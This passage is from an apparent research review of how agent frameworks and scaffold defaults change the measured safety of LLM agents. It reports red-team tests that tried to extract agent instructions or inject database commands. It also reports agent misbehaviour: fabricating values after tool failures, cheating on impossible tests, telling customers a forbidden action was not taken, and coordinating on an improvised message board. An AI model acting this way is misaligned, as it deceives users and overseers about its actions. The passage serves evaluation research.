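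Debates between agents show a similar pattern. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Errors in using tools or evidence were about equally common in both groups, at 38% and 39%. But the agents failed to recover from an error in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer. These agents exchanged arguments over several rounds, so the results may not apply to a single handoff between specialists.

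### From a blank balance to a loan

Suppose a bank uses three agents to handle small loans and requires borrowers to have at least $2,500 in savings. A customer with $140 in savings asks to borrow $2,000.

1. The balance lookup times out. The tool's code returns the status "ok" and an empty balance.
2. The lookup agent writes, "The customer has $2,940 in savings."
3. The framework passes this sentence to the loan agent, which approves the loan.
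4. The payment agent sends the customer $2,000.

The loan agent applied the bank's rule correctly to a false balance. With CrewAI's default for sequential tasks, it would receive the lookup agent's answer but not the empty result that the lookup returned. In a LangGraph workflow with shared messages, the empty result could still be in the history, and the loan agent might notice it. In an AutoGen team with the standard assistant, the empty result might go straight to the loan agent, which could then invent the balance itself.

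Let *u* be the share of failed lookups that arrive marked as successes, *f* the chance that the lookup agent then invents a balance, *c* the chance that the loan agent catches it, and *a* the chance that an uncaught false balance leads to a payment. Then:

harm rate among failed lookups = *u* × *f* × (1 − *c*) × *a*

The single-agent tests by Sethi and colleagues suggest an *f* of about 0.19 under their deployment prompt. With invented values of 0.5 for *u*, 0.1 for *c* and 0.9 for *a*, about 77 of every 1,000 failed lookups would end in a wrongful loan. Raising *c* to 0.5 would reduce that to about 43. Including the tool result in the handoff could raise *c*, but no experiment described here measured by how much.

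Evidence for the links comes from different kinds of systems:

| Link | Evidence | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool failure looks like a success | Tests of real services | Tools without a team |
| An agent invents a value | Experiments with unusable tool results | Single agents |
| A false value spreads through the team | In 25 runs, the failure became visible a median of five steps after a fabrication | Multi-agent runs, though not all fabrications followed a tool failure |
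| The next agent accepts defective evidence | Runs with missing or altered fields | AutoGen workflows with deliberate faults |
| The next agent takes a harmful action | None | Inferred |

In *AgentCheck* (2026), five single-agent set-ups passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool call failed outright, but only about 4.8 out of 10 when the tool returned bad data.

The last step is plausible because the loan agent's job is to approve loans, and it has no reason to refuse a customer who appears to qualify. A payment tool that checked the balance itself could stop the loan regardless of what the agents had written, if it treated an empty balance as a failed check.

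## Does changing the framework change measured safety?

Changing the framework or scaffold can change a model's measured safety by tens of percentage points, but whether safety rises or falls often depends on the model. Most published comparisons also change several things at once, so they don't show what any single default does. In the best-known test of AutoGen against CrewAI, for example, AutoGen's agents refused more attacks, but the two teams had different structures and mostly received differently worded attacks.

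### AutoGen and CrewAI under attack

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built the same university information system in AutoGen and in CrewAI. Each version had seven agents, with an orchestrator that received the user's request and specialists for areas such as grades, fees and course registration. They ran 13 attack scenarios on each version with each of five models, for a total of 130 runs. The attacks tried to extract the agents' instructions and tool descriptions, reach addresses on a private network, misuse code execution, or slip database commands into ordinary input.

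| Model | Refused in AutoGen | Refused in CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Nova Pro | 8 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| All | 34 of 65 (52.3%) | 20 of 65 (30.8%) |

All five models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Two of the models, Grok 2 and Nova Pro, also account for 10 of the 14 extra refusals in AutoGen. Without them, the gap between the frameworks shrinks from 21.5 percentage points to about 10.

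If the 130 runs were independent, the uncertainty in the gap would be:

standard error = √(0.523 × 0.477 / 65 + 0.308 × 0.692 / 65) = 8.4 points

95% interval = 21.5 ± 1.96 × 8.4, or about 5 to 38 points

The runs were not independent, because every model faced the same 13 attacks and seven of those were variations on extracting instructions or tools. An attack that suits CrewAI's structure could succeed against several models. The 65 runs per framework therefore provide less information about attacks in general than 65 unrelated attacks would.

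Comparing the same attack on the same model across the two frameworks gives a clearer result for these particular attacks. The outcome was the same in 51 of the 65 pairs. In the other 14, the attack succeeded only in CrewAI. Chance alone would rarely produce such a one-sided split, so the two systems probably differed.

The refusal rate is an imperfect measure of safety, however. Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as rejected if the agents passed it around in circles, so a breakdown could count as a defence. In CrewAI, Grok 2 invented a web page for an address that did not exist, and they counted this as a successful attack although it revealed nothing. One of the 13 scenarios was a baseline request for what they call legitimate student data, which an agent might have been right to answer.

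### Differences in structure and wording

In the AutoGen version, agents passed control and the full conversation directly to one another. In the CrewAI version, the orchestrator kept control, assigned subtasks and collected the answers, and the specialists never communicated with each other. A system's topology is the arrangement of which agents can pass work to which. Neither framework requires the topology it was tested with, since AutoGen agents can also speak in a fixed order and CrewAI can run tasks in sequence.

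Nguyen and Husain attribute AutoGen's higher refusal rate to its topology. They argue that each handoff gives the model another chance to refuse, and that a specialist that sees the full conversation can recognise an attack that a short task description would hide. The second explanation fits what CrewAI passes on when one agent delegates to another. But every AutoGen run used handoffs and every CrewAI run used central delegation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the topology.

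The wording of the attacks also differed between frameworks. Nguyen and Husain's appendix gives separate versions for 11 of the 13 scenarios, although they describe their prompts as identical across frameworks. Some changes only matched each framework's vocabulary, but in one scenario the CrewAI version targeted the orchestrator and the AutoGen version targeted a specialist. In the two scenarios with identical wording, agents refused five of ten attacks in AutoGen and three of ten in CrewAI, but ten attacks per framework are far too few to show whether the framework made a difference.

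Let *f* be the effect of the framework's own code and defaults, *t* the effect of the topology and *w* the effect of the wording. Ignoring any interactions between them:

*f* + *t* + *w* = 21.5 points

One measurement can't determine three unknowns. Running the AutoGen agents under central delegation, with their wording unchanged, would measure *t*. If their refusal rate then fell from 52% to 31%, the topology could explain the whole gap. Nguyen and Husain's conclusion that AutoGen has stronger baseline security than CrewAI depends on *f* being large, which they did not test.

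Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, made a more closely matched comparison earlier in 2025. It built a three-agent investment assistant in both frameworks with the same instructions, models and tools, and ran nine attack scenarios. It found that most of the risks were "largely framework-agnostic" because they came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools. This is compatible with Nguyen and Husain's results, since an attack can work in both frameworks but succeed more often in one, and most of their paired runs had the same outcome.

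Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to LangGraph in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*. They ran 12 experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, all with the older model GPT-4o-mini. All four frameworks had the same outcome in six of the ten experiments that did not involve memory.

Added checks made a much clearer difference than the choice of framework. In one experiment, an attacker planted text in a document requesting a protected file, and one agent passed the request to another that could read the file. The file's contents leaked in all four frameworks without a check on who had the authority to make the request, and in none with it. The protected version also withheld the file-reading tool after a failed check, so the result reflects the combined effect of both measures.

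The frameworks differed more when the researchers put false claims into the conversation history. Agents repeated the claims in 66.9% of responses in OpenClaw, 78.0% in LangChain, 92.6% in LangGraph and 92.8% in AutoGen. But this comparison has the same confound as before, because each framework ran a different workflow. The LangChain agent answered directly, the LangGraph system drafted an answer and then verified it, and the AutoGen system paired a responder with a critic.

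OpenClaw's rate may also be lower partly because its agents were worse at repeating any information correctly. Their accuracy in clean conversations was only 61.3%, compared with 87.5% to 90.7% for the other frameworks. Given these differences, Lazer and colleagues are right not to rank the frameworks by security.

### Sixty thousand answers with and without a scaffold

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared scaffolds while keeping the model and questions fixed. Gringras pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Six models current in February 2026 answered questions from four safety benchmarks. These covered social bias, truthfulness, the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

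Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** is an agent loop in which the model reasons in text before each action.
- **The multi-agent scaffold** has a critic review the first answer, which the first agent may then revise once.
- **Map-reduce** splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call.

The study produced 60,112 scored evaluations:

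| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from direct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The first two effects fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter. Map-reduce led to about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras had used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, to build much of the evaluation software, but map-reduce still lowered the rate of safe answers by 5.6 points with Opus excluded.

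Much of that loss came from missing answer options. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually left the options out of the sub-questions. In a sample of 150 runs, the splitting step received the options 75 times, but none of the separate calls received them more than five times. The final call received the full question, but it used answers written without the options.

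Gringras then put the options back into every sub-question, with an instruction to consider them, and reran 200 questions on five models:

| Model | Safe, direct | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
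| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Under map-reduce, the model did part of its work from an incomplete question, much as an agent may work from a summary that omits the user's rule. A lower benchmark score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model became more willing to do harm. The options may not explain all of the recovery, since the added instruction and the separate run could also have contributed.

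These scaffolds were purpose-built, not the defaults of AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph. They also involved far less action than a real agent run. The ReAct scaffold had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt, and the models called a tool in 3,517 of 14,441 records. The near-zero effect of the ReAct scaffold is therefore weak evidence about agents that can send emails or delete files.

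Two systems described as "map-reduce" can produce very different safety results, depending on implementation details. In a small test of 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points. A map-reduce chain built in the LangChain framework, in which the separate calls also received the original question, lowered it by only 4.

### How a small average can hide large effects

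Across the whole study, scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The first figure sounds negligible, but it is compatible with map-reduce's 7-point drop. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation is between individual answers. With the four rates in the table above, the average rate is 73.65%, and:

total variance = 0.7365 × (1 − 0.7365) = 0.194

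variance between the four set-ups = 0.00086

share explained = 0.00086 / 0.194 = 0.44%

When the scaffold explains only a small share of the variance, knowing which scaffold was used doesn't help much in predicting a single answer, but switching scaffolds could still cause harm for someone who handles thousands of requests.

Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. The table gives the share of answers in which models resisted agreeing with the user. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because the provider served a different model for those questions.

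| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Pooled | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The changes for Opus and Llama differ by 35.6 points, but they nearly cancel out in the average. A developer using Opus who relied on the pooled result would expect no change but get many more sycophantic answers.

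Part of the difference may depend on whether the scaffold's sub-questions mentioned the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Gringras found that 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic when they did, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus included such details in about half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama in about a quarter. The analysis was exploratory, so the details may have accompanied the sycophantic answers without causing them.

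Opposite effects can also cancel out within one benchmark. The critic in the multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions where the passage did not contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage did. The critic seems to have made models more cautious in general, which helped only when "cannot be determined" was correct.

The critic's instructions matter as well as its presence. In another test, Gringras kept a chain of four calls fixed and changed only what the calls were told to check. Minimal instructions changed accuracy on bias questions by at most 4 points in any model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points. A researcher who compares two topologies but also changes the prompts could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the topology.

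### Agents that take actions

Studies of agents that act also find that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often agents damaged correct work after users falsely accused them of making mistakes. Grok-4.5 did so in 27.3% of cases in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode. MiniMax-M3's rate was 6.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower in the three other scaffolds than in Claude Code. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% in all four.

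The differences can be much larger when an attacker adapts to the agent's replies. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), one adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of harmful requests to GPT-5.5 without a scaffold, but on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside scaffolds for scientific work. Other combinations of model and scaffold left compliance with harmful requests largely unchanged or reduced it. *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports that attack success rates for the same model varied more than fourfold between scaffolds. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes.

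In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, the choice of scaffold affected stronger models more than weaker ones, because the weaker ones often caused harm in every scaffold. If this holds elsewhere, tests of cheap, older models such as GPT-4o-mini could understate a framework's effect on current ones.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its total score does not. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared two scaffolds for the model Qwen on 570 cases. Qwen succeeded in 75 cases only with the first scaffold and in 59 only with the second, so the outcomes differed in 23.5% of cases while the totals differed by less than 3 points. With GLM, one group of tasks had almost the same failure rate in both scaffolds. In one scaffold, 66% of runs failed because the agent acted too early and 1% because it never acted. In the other scaffold, the figures were 29% and 37%. An agent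 that acts too early could delete or send something by mistake, so scaffolds with equal failure rates might have quite different rates of harm.

Some comparisons find no effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no average difference between three scaffolds across seven models, although it measured completed tasks rather than safety. The four scaffolds Li tested had similar rates of duplicated actions, but adding a single retry setting had a large effect. Comparing whole products can therefore miss the effect of one component.

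### A bank assistant with one part changed

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) came closer to isolating components. Four open-weight models worked as assistants in a simulated bank, handling 156 cases such as refunds, loan withdrawals and suspicious transfers. Huyut built five scaffolds and ran every model on every case in each, for a total of 3,120 episodes. A program scored the actions the agent carried out, and any forbidden action the agent requested went through.

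Three of the scaffolds each made one main change to a basic tool loop:

| Scaffold | Episodes with a violation | Difference from the basic loop |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop, with all the bank's rules in the prompt | 9.6% | |
| Agent has to search for the rules | 11.5% | Could be chance (p = 0.10) |
| Long, harmless customer history added | 11.1% | Small (p = 0.02) |
| Second copy of the model reviews each action and message | 6.4% | Clear (p < 0.001) |

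The reviewer reduced violations by a third without making the agents refuse more permitted requests, though it nearly doubled the text the models processed. It didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, probably because the reviewer, like the agents, miscounted the days.

Averaged over the four models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the five scaffolds. For qwen3.8-flash-next it ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, which moved the model from last to first among the four. For deepseek-v4.1-flash it varied by less than 2 points. The test of whether the scaffold's effect depends on the model fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so this study supports the pattern but would not establish it alone.

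Huyut's components resemble design choices in frameworks, such as how much history an agent receives. But the scaffolds were purpose-built and each run had one main agent, so the results don't show what AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph do by default.

### An experiment that would isolate a default

Literature searches up to December 2026 found no study that changes a single default inside AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph and measures safety, but the searches were limited, so one may exist. Chen's small tests of framework summarisers come close, but the LangGraph summarisers were add-ons rather than defaults.

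A suitable experiment would keep the model, prompts, tools and topology the same and change one setting at a time. LangGraph's default of raising an exception when a tool fails would be a good candidate, since one setting returns the error to the model instead. The bank assistant could run under both:

1. **Fix the software.** The researcher installs exact package versions and reads the settings in force during each run, since environment variables and hosting services can change them.
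2. **Check the prompts.** The researcher records every request to the model and confirms that nothing differs except what the setting itself changes.
3. **Choose tasks the setting can affect.** Some tools have to time out, and the agent has to be able to cause harm afterwards. Huyut's first pilot had to be made harder because agents handled at least 97% of cases correctly in every scaffold, leaving almost no violations to compare.
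4. **Run the same tasks under both settings.** The order should be random, so that a change at the model provider doesn't affect only one setting. Repeating some runs with nothing changed, as the researchers behind *What Does a Harness Buy?* did, measures how much results vary by chance.
5. **Score what the agents did.** The researcher reports the failure rate and the harm rate separately, using the record of actions.
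6. **Repeat with several models.** The results should appear for each model as well as on average.

The fifth step matters because agents' messages can be misleading. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action. A scorer who read only the conversation would have recorded these violations as correct refusals.

Scoring software can also create a difference between frameworks. Gringras at first measured a 48-point gap between CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK on a test of factual recall. The scoring program looked for a capital letter as the answer and sometimes counted the word "I". CrewAI's replies were usually a single letter, while the SDK's averaged 765 characters, so the error affected the SDK far more. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points, which Gringras attributes to formatting.

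Prompts are easier to keep fixed within one framework than between two. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, gave LangGraph and CrewAI the same trip-planning task, tools and model. The LangGraph version made four model calls with 138 input tokens in total, while the CrewAI version made seven with 2,677. The researchers could not retrieve all of CrewAI's internal delegation prompts. A comparison of the two frameworks would therefore include prompt differences that researchers may never see unless they record requests as they reach the model.

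Orogat and colleagues also show how to separate the effects of a topology from those of the code that implements it. They compared Concordia, a framework for simulating societies, with a minimal program they wrote using the same structure. Any overhead that disappeared in the minimal program came from Concordia's implementation. A researcher could do the same for safety by building a bare version of CrewAI's central delegation and comparing its harm rate with CrewAI's.

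### How many runs would be enough

Suppose the bank assistant causes harm in 10% of runs under the default, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 15%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real), the number of independent runs needed for each setting is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The experiment would need about 1,360 runs for one model and one setting. Rarer harms would require more, with about 2,300 runs per setting needed to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate. With 65 independent runs per framework, as in Nguyen and Husain's test, a comparison would have 80% power only to detect a gap of about 24 percentage points or more from CrewAI's refusal rate.

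Repeating the same few tasks doesn't provide independent runs. Let *m* be the number of runs per task and *ρ* the correlation between runs of the same task. If each setting has its own tasks, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and the 680 runs become about 1,500.

Using the same tasks under both settings can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose that 7% of tasks lead to harm only under the new setting, 2% lead to harm only under the default, and the rest have the same outcome under both. About 280 tasks, each run once per setting, would be enough to detect the difference. This advantage disappears if outcomes vary so much between runs that the pairs often disagree by chance.

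After testing settings separately, the researcher should test them in pairs, because one default can determine whether another has any effect. Chen's crossing of summarisers and agents shows how informative this can be. In the hypothetical harm rates below, a low step limit ends every run before the conversation is long enough for compaction:

| | Compaction off | Compaction on |
|---|---|---|
| Low step limit | 10% | 10% |
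| High step limit | 10% | 15% |

A researcher who tested compaction only at the low limit would conclude that it was harmless. One who raised the limit only with compaction off would conclude the same about the limit. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of compaction:

(15 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 5 points

Detecting that interaction with 80% power would take about 1,250 independent runs in each of the four cells, or 5,000 per model. Testing every pair of ten settings would take 45 such experiments, so researchers would have to start with the pairs most likely to interact, such as step limits and compaction, or retries and tool-error handling.

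## Do published evaluations report these settings?

Published evaluations usually describe part of the scaffold, but seldom enough to rule out hidden defaults. The omission that affects harm rates most directly concerns runs that reach a limit. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) found that 79 of 102 agent-safety evaluations did not clearly separate these runs from ordinary failures.

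### How Bouke coded the 102 evaluations

The evaluations date from January 2025 to September 2026. Bouke included a study if an agent took more than one step and the study measured at least one of five things: unauthorised actions, stopping when a task is impossible, shortcuts that break the task's specification, running out of budget, or persistence. This excluded single-turn tests of whether a model refuses a harmful request. Bouke searched research archives, conference proceedings and developers' publications until two rounds of queries in a row found nothing new. The counts describe this collection and are not estimates for all safety evaluations.

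| Question | Main result | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent know its budget? | Undetermined in 90 | Yes in 5, partly in 2, no in 3, no budget in 2 |
| Are exhausted runs separate from failures? | No in 79 | Yes in 10, partly in 10, no budget in 2, undetermined in 1 |
| Is safe stopping a recorded outcome? | No in 58 | Yes in 26, partly in 11, merged with failure in 6, undetermined in 1 |
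| What counts as one attempt? | 17 different units | From a single tool call to a minute of running time |

The denominator is 102 throughout, although the first two questions apply to only 100 evaluations because two had no budget.

Bouke overstates the result in the abstract by describing the 79 evaluations as having merged exhaustion with failure. The coding rules also counted an evaluation as a "no" if it never mentioned the distinction, so some of the 79 may have kept the two apart in their data. The count of 90 is weaker still, because it includes cases where the pages Bouke read did not settle the answer. Bouke read the primary source in full for 67 evaluations and relied on partial readings, secondary sources or abstracts for the other 35, so at least 55 of the 90 rest on a full reading.

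The coding was also difficult. When a second coder independently coded 30 of the evaluations, the two coders agreed on the unit of an attempt in only half of them and on whether exhausted runs were separate in about three-quarters. Bouke then used the original sources to settle the answers for 50 evaluations, but the other 52 still depend on a single coder. The exact counts could change, but 79 is far enough above half that the pattern would probably remain.

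An agent stops safely if it declares a task infeasible or refers it to a person, and then takes no further action. Whether the scaffold allows this can greatly change the harm rate. In ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person. Bouke describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A record of outcomes alone would omit these attempts and show only that the agent never stopped.

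Only 15 of the 102 evaluations clearly had several agents acting, and Bouke did not check for framework versions, tool retries or compaction. The audit therefore provides evidence about limits and outcomes, but not about most of the defaults in AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph. Even among the 26 evaluations that released at least some step-by-step records, Bouke could not determine the budget for 13.

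### Three harm rates from the same hundred runs

Suppose an evaluator runs the mailbox agents 100 times. In 30 runs they reach the step limit without having deleted anything they shouldn't. The other 70 runs end by themselves, and seven of those include an unapproved deletion. The evaluator could report either of two rates:

harm rate among all runs = 7 / 100 = 7%

harm rate among runs that ended by themselves = 7 / 70 = 10%

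Neither rate shows what would have happened without the limit. Let *x* be the share of the 30 capped runs that would have led to harm if they had continued. Then:

harm rate without a limit = (7 + 30*x*) / 100

This is 7% if none of them would have caused harm and 37% if all of them would.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In the table, scaffold A is the one above, and scaffold B has a higher limit that stops only five runs:

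| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Capped runs | 30 | 5 |
| Harmful runs | 7 | 8 |
| Harm rate, all runs | 7% | 8% |
| Harm rate, capped runs excluded | 10% | 8.4% |
| Possible range without a limit | 7–37% | 8–13% |

A looks safer than B if the evaluator counts all runs, but less safe if the evaluator excludes the capped ones. Readers can calculate every figure in the table if they know the number of capped runs, but not if they see only "7%".

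Bouke treats a capped run as censored, the term medical researchers use for a patient who is still alive when a study ends. The run was harmless up to the limit, and its later outcome is unknown. If each step has a constant chance *e* of harm and a constant chance *h* of ending the run in any way, the harm rate without a limit is *e*/*h*. In the example, that is 7/70, so the 10% figure is a reasonable estimate if the capped runs would have ended in the same ways as the others.

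They may well not have. Agents often run out of steps because a task is very hard or impossible, and such tasks may tempt them to overstep. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through a message board they had improvised. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. From these figures, Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one:

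(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This ratio compares tasks, not runs, and doesn't measure what capped agents would have done next. But it suggests that *x* could be much higher than 10%.

Evaluators often have a sensible reason for scoring unfinished runs the same as failed ones. *scBench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of single-cell genetic data, gives a score of zero to any run that uses up its 100 steps without writing an answer, since an unfinished analysis is no use to the person who asked for it. But a safety benchmark that checks only for harmful actions would count the same run as safe. The *scBench* software saves a complete record of each run, so a researcher could still separate out the runs that reached the step limit.

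Gringras had a similar problem with answers that the scoring software could not read, and reported results under two scoring rules. The ReAct scaffold lowered Gemini's safety rate by 1.6 percentage points when these answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded. Publishing both figures showed that the direction of the effect depended on the scoring rule.

### What benchmark papers disclose about the scaffold

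Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that used different scaffolds and gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same coding benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not tell whether the scores were comparable. They then audited 12 well-known benchmark papers, eight of them on agent benchmarks, along with the papers' public repositories.

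None of the eight papers received full marks for describing the scaffold. Seven received half marks, and SWE-bench, whose original paper did not use an agent scaffold, received zero. Full marks required a digest, which is a fingerprint of the exact software environment, so a paper could list every setting and still receive half marks. One auditor did all the scoring and read only the abstract and repository for OSWorld and MLE-bench, so those two scores may be too low. Most of the eight benchmarks test capability. Later papers that report results on these benchmarks may describe their scaffolds better.

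Two safety benchmarks for teams of agents, which are not a representative sample, illustrate why the stopping rule matters. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of four agents in AutoGen and CrewAI against six kinds of attack. It specifies how each team works, for example with a central orchestrator or with agents taking turns in a fixed order. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) places one hostile agent in a team to test whether it can get the others to carry out a harmful action. A run in this benchmark, called BAD-ACTS, ends when the orchestrating agent writes a set phrase or after 50 turns.

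A low step limit could reduce measured harm in BAD-ACTS and increase it in TAMAS, even if the agents behaved the same way up to the limit. An attack in BAD-ACTS succeeds only if the team carries out the harmful action, so a run that reaches 50 turns first would count as a failed attack. In TAMAS, some attacks use agents that contradict each other to keep the team from finishing its task. The definition of a successful attack there includes incomplete work, so a run that stops early could count as a success for the attacker.

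Both benchmarks have public code, and a setting fixed in that code is not hidden even if the paper omits it. Their framework versions, retry policies, compaction methods and tool-error handling have not been checked, so these are not counted as omissions.

*Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares seven scaffolds on everyday tasks, shows that a paper can report these settings briefly. It lists each scaffold's version (Claude Code 2.1.220, for example), a cap of 150 turns and a context threshold of 200,000 tokens. It also notes that each scaffold kept its default way of managing context, which is not hidden because the version is listed.

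### Existing checklists

Most older reporting standards were not designed for agent runs. As Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out, model cards describe a trained model, datasheets describe a dataset, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist mainly covers training. Three proposals from 2026 cover agent runs directly.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a "Harness Card" with seven groups of fields. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding problems. Changing the scaffold changed a model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within one scaffold changed it by 2.5 to 5. The scaffold's larger effect is unsurprising because they chose closely matched models and deliberately different scaffolds. They measured solved problems rather than harm, but the result still shows that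 a score reported without its scaffold can be misleading.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a manifest, a structured file that the software writes for each run. Bouke's list of minimum fields follows from what is needed to estimate how harm builds up over a run. The proposals overlap surprisingly little:

| Setting | Harness Card | Manifest | Bouke's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold version | No | Yes | No |
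| Step limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its unit |
| Whether the agent knows the limit | No | No | Yes |
| Retry policy | Yes | No | No |
| Compaction method | Yes | No | No |
| Format of tool errors | Yes | No | No |
| Separate count of exhausted runs | No | Partly, as timeouts and loops | Yes |

A paper could complete the manifest without mentioning retries or compaction, though a reader could look up the defaults from the scaffold's version. The Harness Card includes the settings but not the version, so a reader could not look up any default the authors overlooked. It is also the only one of the three with a field for how agents delegate work to one another.

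Some checklists mention scaffolds only in general terms or focus on other matters. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) proposes a 13-item checklist for language model evaluations that covers scaffolding and tool access. The scorecard in Gringras's scaffold study shows safety rates for each combination of benchmark and set-up but has no fields for the step limit, retries or compaction.

### Fields that would make a run reproducible

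No single checklist covers all the defaults that earlier experiments found to matter. The following fields would cover most of them:

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the framework's packages | Defaults change between releases |
| Model identifier and date of the run | A provider can change the model behind a name |
| Settings in force, printed at the start of the run | Environment variables and hosting services can override the program |
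| Step limit, its unit, and whether the agent knows it | Frameworks count different things, and an agent may act differently near a limit it knows about |
| Reason each run ended | Readers can calculate the harm rate with and without capped runs |
| Retries at every layer, and any idempotency keys | A hidden retry can repeat a payment |
| Compaction trigger, method, summarising model and prompt | Each can affect whether a user's rule survives |
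| Text the model receives after a tool error | Agents fabricate more often when nothing marks the failure |
| Material that each agent receives in a handoff | An agent cannot check evidence it never gets |
| Log of every request sent to the model | The log can reveal problems that the settings do not |

Even careful reports can omit some of these settings. The full specification of the scaffolds in Zhang and colleagues' experiment covers when the software summarises old steps, but omits the model and prompt used to write the summary. In Chen's experiments, the choice of summarising model strongly affected how often agents broke a rule.

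The date of the run is often missing too. In Gringras's audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, only 18.4% of those available in full text gave the evaluation date. Most fields in the table help readers repeat a run, but the date mainly helps them judge whether they still can, because the provider may no longer serve the same model.

A log of requests takes up more space than any other field, but it can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. In one of Gringras's tests, three production frameworks appeared to increase social bias dramatically because their agents never chose "unknown" as an answer. The program that loaded the questions had left out the answer options, so the agents couldn't choose it. Gringras found the mistake, which no list of framework settings would have revealed, by reading the exact text the models had received.

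The log also records inputs that few people think of as settings, such as the date in the system message. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only that date and found that some scored answers flipped. For four of the models, the total score did not change significantly, so the effect was visible only in individual answers.

An evaluator can use the log to count how many runs still had the user's safety rule in the last request. Gringras recommends this kind of check for instructions that pass through several calls. It would directly measure the loss from compaction and handoffs, which a benchmark score may not show, as Salle and colleagues found for compaction.

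### Whether full configurations are too long to report

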